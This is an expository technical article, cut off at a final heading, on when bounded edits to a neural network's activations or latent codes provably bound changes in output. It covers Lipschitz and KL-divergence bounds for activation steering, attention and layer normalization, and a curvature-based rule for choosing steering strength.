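# When a bounded edit to a model's internal representations guarantees a bounded change in behavior

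## What is edited, what is bounded, and what counts as a change in behavior

A trained neural network turns its input into an output through intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers that one stage computes and passes to the next. Researchers can change the output by altering these vectors while the network runs, without retraining it. In language models, they usually add a fixed vector chosen, for example, to make the text friendlier or more concise, a method called activation steering. In image generators, they adjust the vector of random numbers from which the generator builds a picture. Such edits take little computation and are easy to undo. Their effect on the output is harder to predict, so a proof that an edit of limited size can change the output only by a limited amount would help. Whether such a proof exists depends a good deal on how one defines the size of an edit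 and a change in the output.

### Two kinds of edit

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their result to what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large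 Language Models* (2026), the update at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output.

Here, an activation is the vector h_ℓ at one layer and one token position. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL, it has 1,600 entries. Each layer adds its output to this vector and passes the sum to the next layer, so anything a researcher adds at layer 6 reaches all the layers above it.

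After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits z, one score per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and a decoding procedure picks a token, most simply by sampling from p. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the computation.

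Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The difference is a steering vector. They multiplied it by a coefficient (the steering strength), added it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The unedited model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the edited model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector made from the word "weddings", added at the most effective layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. At a coefficient of 100, a similar vector still produced text about weddings, but the text was becoming incoherent.

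The other kind of edit changes a latent code, the vector from which a generative model produces its output. In *Rethinking Refinement*, Peng and Gao (2026) worked with image generators that turn a code z of random numbers into an image G(z) step by step. Running such a generator backwards turns real images into codes, but the distribution of these codes differs slightly from the one from which random codes are drawn. Peng and Gao therefore trained a second network to add a shift δ to each random code, moving it toward the codes of real images. The original generator, unchanged, then produces the image G(z + δ). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this method, called latent refinement, lowered the FID (a standard distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones) from 3.95 to 1.46. Making the shift in ten steps instead of one lowered it only to 2.18, which Peng and Gao attribute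 to the extra steps carrying codes past the best correction.

The FID describes the whole set of images, so a better score does not bound how much any one image changes. The score can improve even when an image of a 3 turns into an 8.

### The form of a guarantee

Let h be the activation or latent code, δ the edit, and f everything the network computes afterwards. A guarantee then has the form

for every edit δ of length at most ε, the change from f(h) to f(h + δ) is at most η.

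‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A certificate is a proven limit of this form, together with a statement of the inputs and edits it applies to.

*On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) gives a typical example for latent codes. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, then moving a code by ε moves the image by at most Lε. The theorem assumes L, so η is unknown until someone supplies a number for L. For steering, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, use a vector that shortens a model's written reasoning. They choose its strength so that the next-token probabilities stay within 0.001 of the original ones, on a scale defined below. The two statements have the same form but guarantee rather different things because of four choices.

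A guarantee applies to a set of inputs, which may be a single activation, a region, or every vector. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The global Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For f(x) = 3x it is 3. The function f(x) = x² has no global constant because its slope grows without limit, but if x stays between 0 and 1, a constant of 2 works. In several dimensions, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. The function f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, x₂/2) has a Jacobian with 3 and ½ on its diagonal, so an edit of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.3 along the first coordinate or by 0.05 along the second. The largest stretching factor, here 3, is the norm of the Jacobian. For a smooth function, the norm at a point equals the local Lipschitz constant there, and its supremum over all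 points equals the global one. A Jacobian measured at one activation strictly covers only vanishingly small edits to that activation. To cover edits of length ε, one has to bound the Jacobian's norm at every point the edit could pass through, and repeat the calculation for each new prompt because the activation changes.

The set of allowed edits matters just as much. "Every δ of length at most ε" includes all directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, most of which nobody would ever use. Azizi and colleagues fix a direction v and vary only the strength γ, so they need a bound only along that line. In the small example above, an edit to only the second coordinate has a constant of ½ instead of 3. The number and location of edited positions also matter. Turner and colleagues add their vector at the start of the prompt, while Azizi and colleagues add theirs at every token the model generates.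 An edit of length ε at each of 100 positions has a combined length of 10ε.

Bounding a change in behavior also requires a way to measure change in the output. For an image, this can be the distance between pixel values, and for a language model, the distance between logits. But a language model's output is random, and most people who ask about its behavior are asking about probabilities. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore starts from the distribution of outputs that a model produces with a fixed decoding procedure. It defines behavior as the expected values of measurements on those outputs, such as an evaluator's score, so a change in behavior is a change in those expected values.

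Two ways of comparing distributions recur in the literature. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) it is 0.1. If an edit changes the distribution by at most 0.1 in total variation, the average of any score between 0 and 1 also moves by at most 0.1. This limit is absolute, so it may be too loose for rare events. A total variation of 0.001 allows an outcome's probability to rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. The second measure is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), measured in nats. For the same pair it is 0.0204, or 0.0201 with the distributions swapped. The order matters slightly here and can matter a great deal elsewhere. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), which in this case gives 0.101 against a true value of 0.1. The budget of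 0.001 nats that Azizi and colleagues set keeps total variation below about 0.022.

The last choice is how many tokens the budget covers. Their budget applies only to the next token, but a reply may run to hundreds. Each token affects the ones after it, so small changes can add up, and a behavior that depends on a threshold can switch abruptly.

### Why length alone is hard to read

An edit of length 1 may be enormous or negligible, depending on the length of the activation it is added to. Turner and colleagues found that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at the strength they used, was nearly ten times as long as the activation at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. They roughly estimated that about 90% of what the later layers received then came from the vector and the rest from the prompt, yet the model still wrote coherent, angry text.

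The ratio matters because of layer normalization. Before each block, and again before the logits, a transformer rescales the activation to a standard length. Leaving aside some learned adjustments, Ferrando and colleagues describe this length as √d for d dimensions, which is 40 in GPT-2-XL. If the activation has length 100, an edit of length 1 can turn it by at most 0.6 degrees, which moves the rescaled activation by 0.4. If the activation has length 2, the same edit can turn it by up to 30 degrees, which moves the rescaled activation by about 21.

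Activation lengths do differ this much. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that they grow exponentially with depth in every model tested, so an edit that overwhelms an early layer may have little effect in a late one. Models also differ from each other. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied one recipe for steering vectors to Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that the raw vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. The combination of raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and a particular way of scoring had made larger models look easier to steer. Correcting any one of the three removed the trend. Wu and colleagues recommend stating strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly rescales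 each steering vector to the length of the mean activation at its layer.

Even the relative length of an edit leaves out its direction, which also affects how much behavior changes. When Turner and colleagues replaced the anger vector with random vectors of equal length, the random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more.

### From logits to probabilities

One step between edit and behavior, from logits to next-token probabilities, has a short and complete proof. Suppose an edit somewhere in the network changes the logits from z to z + d, and the next-token probabilities from p to p̃. Azizi and colleagues bound the divergence between p and p̃ as follows.

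Let A(z) = ln Σ e^(z_i). Since ln p_i = z_i − A(z), the definition of KL divergence becomes

KL(p‖p̃) = A(z + d) − A(z) − Σ p_i d_i.

The gradient of A is p, so the right-hand side is the gap between A and its tangent at z. Only curvature can open such a gap. The curvature of A is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has entries p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Adding up the curvature on the way from z to z + d gives

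KL(p‖p̃) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dᵀ[diag(p_t) − p_t p_tᵀ]d dt,

where p_t stands for the probabilities at z + td.

It remains to limit the matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, points out that dᵀ[diag(p) − ppᵀ]d equals Σ p_i d_i² − (Σ p_i d_i)², which is the variance of the logit change d_i when one draws token i with probability p_i. A quantity that lies between a and b has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4. With a and b as the smallest and largest entries of d, (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2‖d‖², so the variance is at most ½‖d‖². In other words, no eigenvalue of the matrix exceeds ½. The weight (1 − t) integrates to another ½, and therefore

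KL(p‖p̃) ≤ ¼‖d‖².

Exchanging z and z + d gives the same limit for KL(p̃‖p). Nair proves that the constant ½ is exact, because the norm of the matrix approaches ½ as two tokens come to share all the probability equally. Nair also lists several papers that use 1 instead and one that reports ¼, which is too small. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives ½‖d‖² as its limit on the KL divergence, which is correct but twice as large as it needs to be.

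The bound is nearly tight for the earlier pair of distributions. Raising one logit by 0.203 and lowering the other by the same amount moves the probabilities of two tokens from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). The bound on the KL divergence is 0.0206 nats, and the true value is 0.0204. If the probabilities start at (0.999, 0.001), the same logit change gives a divergence of about 0.00007. Raising both logits by 0.203 doesn't change the probabilities. Entesari and colleagues explain these differences by the variance of the logit change under the model's own probabilities. For small edits, the KL divergence is about half this variance, which is zero when the same constant is added to every logit.

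With a large vocabulary the bound can be very loose. If an edit moves each of 50,000 logits by 0.1, half of them up and half down, then ‖d‖ is about 22 and the bound is 125 nats. Under Pinsker's inequality, a divergence above 2 nats is compatible with any total variation, so as a limit on total variation the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to exclude any value. Yet the logit changes span a range of only 0.2, so their variance is at most 0.01 and the actual divergence is at most 0.005 nats.

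Sampling at temperature T divides both the logits and d by T, so the bound roughly doubles at T = 0.7. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, and a tiny edit can push a token across the cutoff, after which the KL divergence may be infinite. Azizi and colleagues generated text at temperature 0.7 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, but their budget of 0.001 nats applies to the plain softmax probabilities.

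With those qualifications, the inequality holds for any model, any prompt and any change in the logits. If the layers between the edit and the logits stretch distances by a factor of at most L, an edit of length ε changes the next-token distribution by at most ¼L²ε² nats. A logit change of length up to 0.063 keeps this within 0.001 nats, and so does an edit of length up to 0.0063 if L is 10. Entesari and colleagues edit the vector that enters the final matrix. There, L is the matrix's largest stretching factor, which anyone with the weights can compute. For an edit further back, L has to account for every normalization, attention and feedforward block in between, and standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

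## Worst-case proofs from Lipschitz constants

To bound the worst-case effect of an edit, one bounds how much each part of the network can stretch distances, then combines these limits into a single constant L for everything after the edit. The output then changes by at most L times the size of the edit, for every prompt and every direction of the edit. This takes some care in standard transformers, because attention has no finite constant on its own and normalization has a large one.

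### From single layers to a whole network

A weight matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its largest singular value, which a computer can find quickly even for large matrices. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change distances. Most of the simple nonlinear functions between matrices have a Lipschitz constant of 1, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one function has constant L₁ and the next has L₂, the two in sequence have a constant of at most L₁L₂. A feedforward block with two matrices and a ReLU between them therefore has a constant of at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

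When a network adds two functions, their constants add. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), which trains transformers to keep these constants small, uses the two rules to bound a model's constant layer by layer. In a transformer, each block adds its output f(x) to the activation x it received. Passing x along unchanged has a constant of 1, so if f has constant L, the sum x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L. A stack of m such blocks has a constant of at most (1 + L)^m.

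The limit grows quickly with the number of blocks. A 16-layer transformer has 32 blocks, two in each layer. If every block has L = 1, the limit is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. With L = 0.1, it is about 21.

If we know only that L = 1, 2³² is the best possible bound for 32 blocks, because a block that outputs a copy of its input has L = 1 and doubles every edit. A block that outputs the negative of its input also has L = 1, but it removes the edit entirely, because its output cancels the input it is added to. A Lipschitz constant doesn't measure direction, so the bound has to allow for every block pushing the edit further the same way. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a simple chain in which the blocks alternately add and subtract a fraction a of the current value. For a = ½ and 32 blocks, an edit shrinks to 1% of its length, while the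 product of the constants allows it to grow 430,000-fold.

Only the blocks after an edit can amplify it. In the example with L = 1, the bound on amplification is a factor of 4.3 billion for an edit before the first block, 65,536 for an edit halfway through, and 16 for an edit with four blocks left. Ignoring the final normalization and the output matrix, we can calculate which edits are guaranteed to keep the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities within 0.001 nats. With four blocks left, the proof covers edits up to a length of about 0.004. Before the first block, it covers edits only up to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to be useful for steering. The bound is tighter for late edits because it multiplies fewer constants, but this alone doesn't mean that late edits change behavior less.

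A slightly better bound is available for the step from the last activation to the logits. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) points out that a token's logit changes by at most the length of that token's row in the output matrix times the size of the change in the activation. If no logit changes by more than B, the variance argument for the softmax gives a KL divergence of at most ½B², regardless of vocabulary size.

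### Why attention has no global constant

For each position i, attention scores every position j by a product of the two activations, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the activations after multiplying them by a matrix. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that no finite Lipschitz constant covers this operation for all inputs. The idea of the proof can be seen in the case where each activation is a single number and the score is a·x_i·x_j for some fixed a.

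Suppose x_i = 0. All scores for position i are then zero, all N positions get the weight 1/N, and the output is the plain average of the inputs. Now move x_i slightly above zero. If a is positive, positions with large x_j gain weight and those with small x_j lose it, and the further apart the x_j lie, the faster the average moves. Kim and colleagues show that the derivative of the output with respect to x_i at this point is

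a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N,

where Var is the variance of the inputs. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative, and the Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the largest derivative.

With a = 1 and three positions holding 0, s and −s, the derivative is (2s² + 1)/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. When s = 100, changing the first number from 0 to 0.1 moves the output at that position from 0 to almost 100, because nearly all the weight goes to the second position.

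Kim and colleagues extend the proof to activations of any dimension and to several attention heads (parallel copies of the operation with their own matrices), and show that adding bias terms doesn't help. The proof needs activations of unlimited magnitude, but only three positions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* at one point traces the problem to unlimited sequence length instead.

### Attention when activations stay in a ball

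If no activation is longer than some R, the variance can't grow without limit and a finite constant exists. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated a bound on it. Let n be the number of positions, V the matrix that attention applies to the activations it averages, and A the matrix that defines the scores, including the usual scaling. For one head, the constant is at most

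√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

In language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For this masked attention, Castin and colleagues replace 4n + 1 with n + 1, which roughly halves the bound when R is large. In both cases the bound grows with the square of the activations' length and the square root of the number of positions.

The square root comes from edits that many positions copy. Suppose every position puts all its attention on the first one. An edit of length ε there can move each of the n outputs by ‖V‖ε, for a combined change of length √n‖V‖ε. Castin and colleagues prove that this rate can't be improved for texts of realistic length. When V is the identity matrix, some inputs in the ball have a local constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, as long as n stays below a limit that grows exponentially with R². In pretrained GPT-2 and BERT (an older language model),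 this limit is far larger than the length of any text. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), which is enormous for activations of ordinary length.

The constant can grow more slowly on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles to BERT and GPT-2, and computed the norm of the Jacobian of single attention layers at each passage. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4). At that rate, a text 100 times as long would have a constant about 3 times as large, compared with 10 times in the worst case. On inputs they built to maximize sensitivity, the norm grew as √n. In the pretrained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n on real text. This is consistent with the theorem because that model's activations also tended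 to be longer in longer passages, and the bound rises with R². Castin and colleagues therefore describe n^(1/4) as a minimum for real data.

They also show that the inputs in Kim and colleagues' proof are very unusual. For almost any arrangement of activations, multiplying all of them by a large enough number makes each position attend to a single other position. Small edits then hardly change the attention weights, and the local constant stays near or below ‖V‖√n, however large R becomes. The example with 0, s and −s is an exception because the position at 0 gives all positions equal weight, however large s is. A worst-case proof has to cover such ties even if they never occur in practice.

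### Normalization limits length but can amplify edits

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that every existing upper bound on attention's Lipschitz constant assumes bounded inputs. They consider this a minor restriction because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That argument doesn't cover steering, since a large enough steering strength can push an activation far outside the range that text produces. In this case, layer normalization keeps the constant finite.

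Layer normalization subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry and divides by their spread, σ = √(variance + c), where c is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Emadi proves that the root mean square of the result is at most the largest |γ| plus the largest |β|, however long the original activation was. With γ = 1, β = 0 and the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, no activation that enters attention is longer than √768, or about 28. Castin and colleagues' formula then applies with R = √768 to every prompt and every edit.

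The normalization itself also stretches distances, by a factor that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives from the Jacobian. Without γ and β, the Jacobian is 1/σ times a matrix that removes any change common to all entries, shrinks changes along the centered activation, and leaves changes in all other directions alone, so the Jacobian's norm is 1/σ. Since σ is at least √c, the norm is at most 1/√c, which is about 316 for c = 10⁻⁵. Including γ multiplies this bound by at most the largest |γ|.

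The norm comes close to 316 when the entries are almost equal. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses the activation (100, 100, 100), which is long but has equal entries. Adding (0.001, 0, −0.001) to it changes the normalized vector from zero to about (0.31, 0, −0.31), which is 306 times as long as the edit. In RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean, only activations close to zero are this sensitive.

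Ordinary activations are far from the points of near-zero spread. A GPT-2-XL activation with length 100 and mean zero has a spread of 2.5, so normalization shrinks small edits to it. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* describes a model whose architecture helps keep the spread away from zero. The model applies the same block repeatedly and feeds the original input back in at each pass. When only the model's running state was scaled down, this input kept the spread at about 0.8 or more, and the block's local Lipschitz constant leveled off near 4.

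A proof that covers all edits can't assume that activations stay away from zero, because the edit δ = −h takes any activation h to exactly zero. An edit much shorter than the activation can't do this at the first normalization it meets, but the proof would also have to rule it out at every later normalization. Without such an argument, the constant of each normalization is 316, and a block that would otherwise have L = 1 contributes a factor of 317 instead of 2.

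### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

Under the same assumptions, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves a smaller limit for unmasked attention, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖). For activations with large norms, it is smaller than the earlier limit by a factor of about 1.7. For masked attention with such activations, Castin and colleagues' limit is still slightly smaller.

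Emadi removed the dependence on n by measuring an edit as the largest change at any single position, instead of combining the changes at all positions into one length. A weighted average of vectors that each move by at most ε also moves by at most ε, so averaging over more positions doesn't increase the bound. Converting the result back to combined lengths can increase the bound by a factor of √n, so the two kinds of bound don't conflict.

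Emadi's measure is often better for steering. The next-token probabilities depend only on the final activation at the last position, so changes at other positions matter only if later layers carry them there. Adding a steering vector of length ε is also a change of size ε in this measure, whether at one position or at all of them.

The table compares the bounds for one head that has the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (768 for activations and 64 within the head), assuming each weight matrix has norm 1 and normalization uses γ = 1 and β = 0.

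| Bound | 100 positions | 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, unmasked | 3,330 | 33,256 |
| Castin and colleagues, masked | 1,671 | 16,629 |
| Yudin and colleagues, unmasked | 1,930 | 19,300 |
| Emadi, largest change at one position | 193 | 193 |

Even so, the bound for a whole model remains enormous. For a layer that normalizes before each block, Emadi's limit is

(1 + L_norm · L_attention)(1 + L_norm · L_feedforward).

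Twelve attention heads, each with a Lipschitz constant of 193, give L_attention = 2,316. With L_norm = 316 and L_feedforward = 1, the bound allows one layer to amplify an edit up to 230 million times, and the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 to amplify it up to about 10¹⁰⁰ times. If someone proved that no activation's spread falls below 1, the limit would drop to about 10⁴⁴. Both limits are too large to constrain next-token probabilities for any edit that a researcher would make.

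Yudin and colleagues also give a bound that uses the attention weights at a particular input. In the Jacobian of attention, the softmax contributes the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p now holds the attention weights of one position. Earlier bounds replaced the norm of this matrix with a constant, but they prove that the norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. This is small both when one position has nearly all the weight and when the weight is spread over many positions. On ViT-L, a transformer for images, this expression overestimated the norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the estimate 2p₁(1 − p₁) from Nair's paper. The resulting bound for attention was clearly lower than earlier ones when averaged over 5,000 images. Like other proofs from local derivatives, it holds at one input and, by continuity, close to it, so it doesn't replace a bound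 for all inputs.

Emadi's experiments suggest that attention weights may help less in the other measure. The factor there is 4q(1 − q), where q is the total weight of a group of positions chosen to bring q as close to ½ as possible. In three 774-million-parameter models, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174 over the first 2,000 training steps, but the median factor stayed above 0.99 of its maximum in every layer Emadi sampled. Some positions with very concentrated attention had much lower values. These findings are compatible with Yudin and colleagues' result. With equal weights on 100 positions, their factor is 0.01 and Emadi's is 1, but their factor multiplies a term that can grow in proportion to the number of positions.

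### Why the true constant is usually unknown

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that calculating the constant of the whole network directly, instead of using the product, is NP-hard even for networks with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it, and each combination of passing and blocking units makes the network act as a different matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices that some input can produce. With 20 units there are about a million combinations, and with 100 units about 10³⁰.

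*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any fixed factor is NP-hard. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so a good estimate may still be possible for a particular network.

The product of the layers' constants is easy to compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks. It is often much too high because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Take a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂/2), followed by one that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁/2, 3x₂). Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. The product would also be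 the same for any other activation function with a constant of 1, so it doesn't reflect the fact that a ReLU can only pass or block a signal. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, every ReLU layer lowers the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product, which comes to almost 100 for five matrices with four ReLU layers between them.

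The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants also far exceeds the true constant in small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a fine grid of test points gives a good approximation of the true constant. With 4 layers, the product was 33 and the grid estimate was 6.6. With 10 layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid estimate was 17. A refined method that takes neighboring layers in pairs and accounts for their directions lowered the 10-layer bound to 2,463, still more than 100 times the grid estimate.

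For the ten-layer network, the product bound guarantees that an edit of length 0.001 to the input can change the output by at most about 19. The grid search suggests that the largest possible change is about 0.017. The bound is correct, but as an estimate of the largest change it is too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

In larger networks, a grid search is impossible, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the true constant from above by the product and from below by the largest Jacobian norm found at a sample of inputs. The lower bound can also be far from the true constant. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the largest Jacobian norm at the data points was 10, while the grid search found 17. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and an approximate version of the refined method gave 5.5 million. Scaman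 and Virmaux call it an open question whether such values are close to the true constant. Showing that they are would require finding an edit that changes the output by nearly as much as the bound allows.

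## Local proofs from derivatives near one activation

A Lipschitz constant for the whole network must hold even at activations that no prompt produces. A researcher can instead compute how strongly the logits respond to one steering vector at one activation, which takes little more than a single pass through the model. To cover an edit of useful size, the researcher also needs a bound on how quickly this response changes as the activation moves.

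### A KL budget for steering strength

Azizi and colleagues use this idea to choose a steering strength. Their theorem concerns a single activation h and a steering vector v of length 1, multiplied by a strength γ. Let J(h) be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to h, and let a = ‖J(h)v‖, the rate at which the logits start to move when h moves along v. The theorem assumes that the Jacobian changes at a limited rate L along the path:

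‖J(h + tv) − J(h)‖ ≤ Lt for every t from 0 to γ.

This L limits changes in the Jacobian, whereas the L of the previous section limited changes in the output.

The total change d in the logits is the integral of the Jacobian along the path. Splitting off the Jacobian at the starting point gives

d = ∫₀^γ J(h + tv)v dt = γJ(h)v + ∫₀^γ [J(h + tv) − J(h)]v dt.

The first term has length aγ. In the second, the integrand has length at most Lt, so the integral has length at most ½Lγ². Therefore ‖d‖ ≤ aγ + ½Lγ², and the inequality KL ≤ ¼‖d‖² gives

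KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)².

Azizi and colleagues instead obtain the remainder ½Lγ² from second derivatives. They argue that the assumption bounds the second derivative everywhere on the path. This isn't quite right, because the assumption only compares each Jacobian with the one at h. The theorem still holds, because the integral above doesn't use that step.

The assumption can require a large L. In a network built only from matrices and ReLUs, the Jacobian is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries between regions. If it jumps by 1 at a distance of 0.01 from h, L must be at least 100 for any edit that crosses that boundary, even though the second derivative at h is zero.

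To keep the divergence within a budget ε, it is enough that aγ + ½Lγ² ≤ 2√ε. This is a quadratic inequality in γ, and the largest strength that satisfies it is

γ = [−a + √(a² + 4L√ε)] / L.

As L approaches zero, γ approaches 2√ε/a, the strength that a purely linear response would allow. If a = 0, the formula gives 2ε^(1/4)/√L.

Azizi and colleagues instead expand the square, drop the term in γ⁴ and solve the remaining cubic equation. Dropping this positive term makes the solution too large, so they multiply it by a safety factor of 1 − Lγ/(4a), or by zero if that factor is negative. The table compares the results for a = 2 and ε = 0.01.

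| L | Linear response only | Direct solution | Cubic with safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0 |

When curvature is small, all three nearly agree. At L = 100, the safety factor removes more than half of the strength the theorem allows, and from about L = 179 it rules out steering. Azizi and colleagues believe that practical cases stay below this point. The direct solution is simpler and never stricter than the theorem requires.

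### Estimated constants and measured results

The theorem gives a certificate only if a and L are correct for the activation being edited. Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 sample activations. At each one, they compute the first and second derivatives of the logits along the steering vector. They use the median length of the first derivatives as a and the 95th percentile of the second derivatives as L.

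About half of the sample activations respond more strongly than the median. In the example with L = 1, a strength of 0.098 keeps the divergence within 0.01 nats where a is 2. Where a is 4, the theorem guarantees only that the same strength keeps it within 0.039 nats. The 95th percentile is a more cautious choice for L, but it describes curvature at the start of each path and could miss a sharp change further along, so the resulting strength is a calibrated estimate.

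The theorem also assumes that v has length 1, while the method adds the average difference between activations for concise and verbose reasoning without rescaling it. The bound still holds if both derivatives refer to this same unscaled vector. If they refer to a unit vector, the actual edit is longer than intended by a factor equal to the length of the steering vector.

Running the model with and without the edit gives the exact divergence for one prompt and one strength, so a bound is useful only for prompts and strengths that nobody has run. The sampled constants guarantee nothing in those cases. Measuring the divergence directly could at least support a statistical statement. If a researcher fixes the strength in advance and the divergence stays within the budget at each of 50 independently drawn activations, then, with 95% confidence, it exceeds the budget at no more than about 6% of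 activations from the same source.

The method works well for shortening reasoning. Azizi and colleagues set ε = 0.001 and tested three models on MATH500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (school-level word problems). The arrows in the table run from the unedited to the steered model.

| Model | Strength | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
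| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.275 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 0.46 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1% → 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 1,530 → 830 | 96.5% → 96.4% |

The reasoning became 34% to 67% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. The vectors also transferred between the two datasets. In the Qwen model, the vector from GSM8K shortened answers on MATH500 to 1,631 tokens with 88.8% accuracy, almost as well as the vector made for MATH500.

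Azizi and colleagues also varied the strength from 0 to 0.5 in the Qwen model on MATH500. Small strengths shortened the reasoning considerably with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond a point close to 0.275, the strength their rule selected. They regard this as support for the theory.

However, the agreement depends on the choice of ε, and the theorem does not link 0.001 nats to the accuracy of a final answer. If curvature is small, the allowed strength grows in proportion to √ε, so a budget of 0.004 nats would have doubled it to 0.55, beyond the strength at which accuracy had already dropped a lot. The same ε worked for three models, which is better evidence that the rule is useful, though three is a small sample.

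The selected strengths also imply very small changes per token. If a and L were accurate, the logit change would have a norm of at most 0.063, and the odds between any two possible next tokens would change by at most about 9% at each edited activation. Such small shifts might still shorten an answer by 61%, because the method edits every generated token and the earlier edited activations also affect later tokens. Alternatively, the estimates of a and L may be too low. Measuring the divergences directly would help decide between these explanations.

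### Taking the model's probabilities into account

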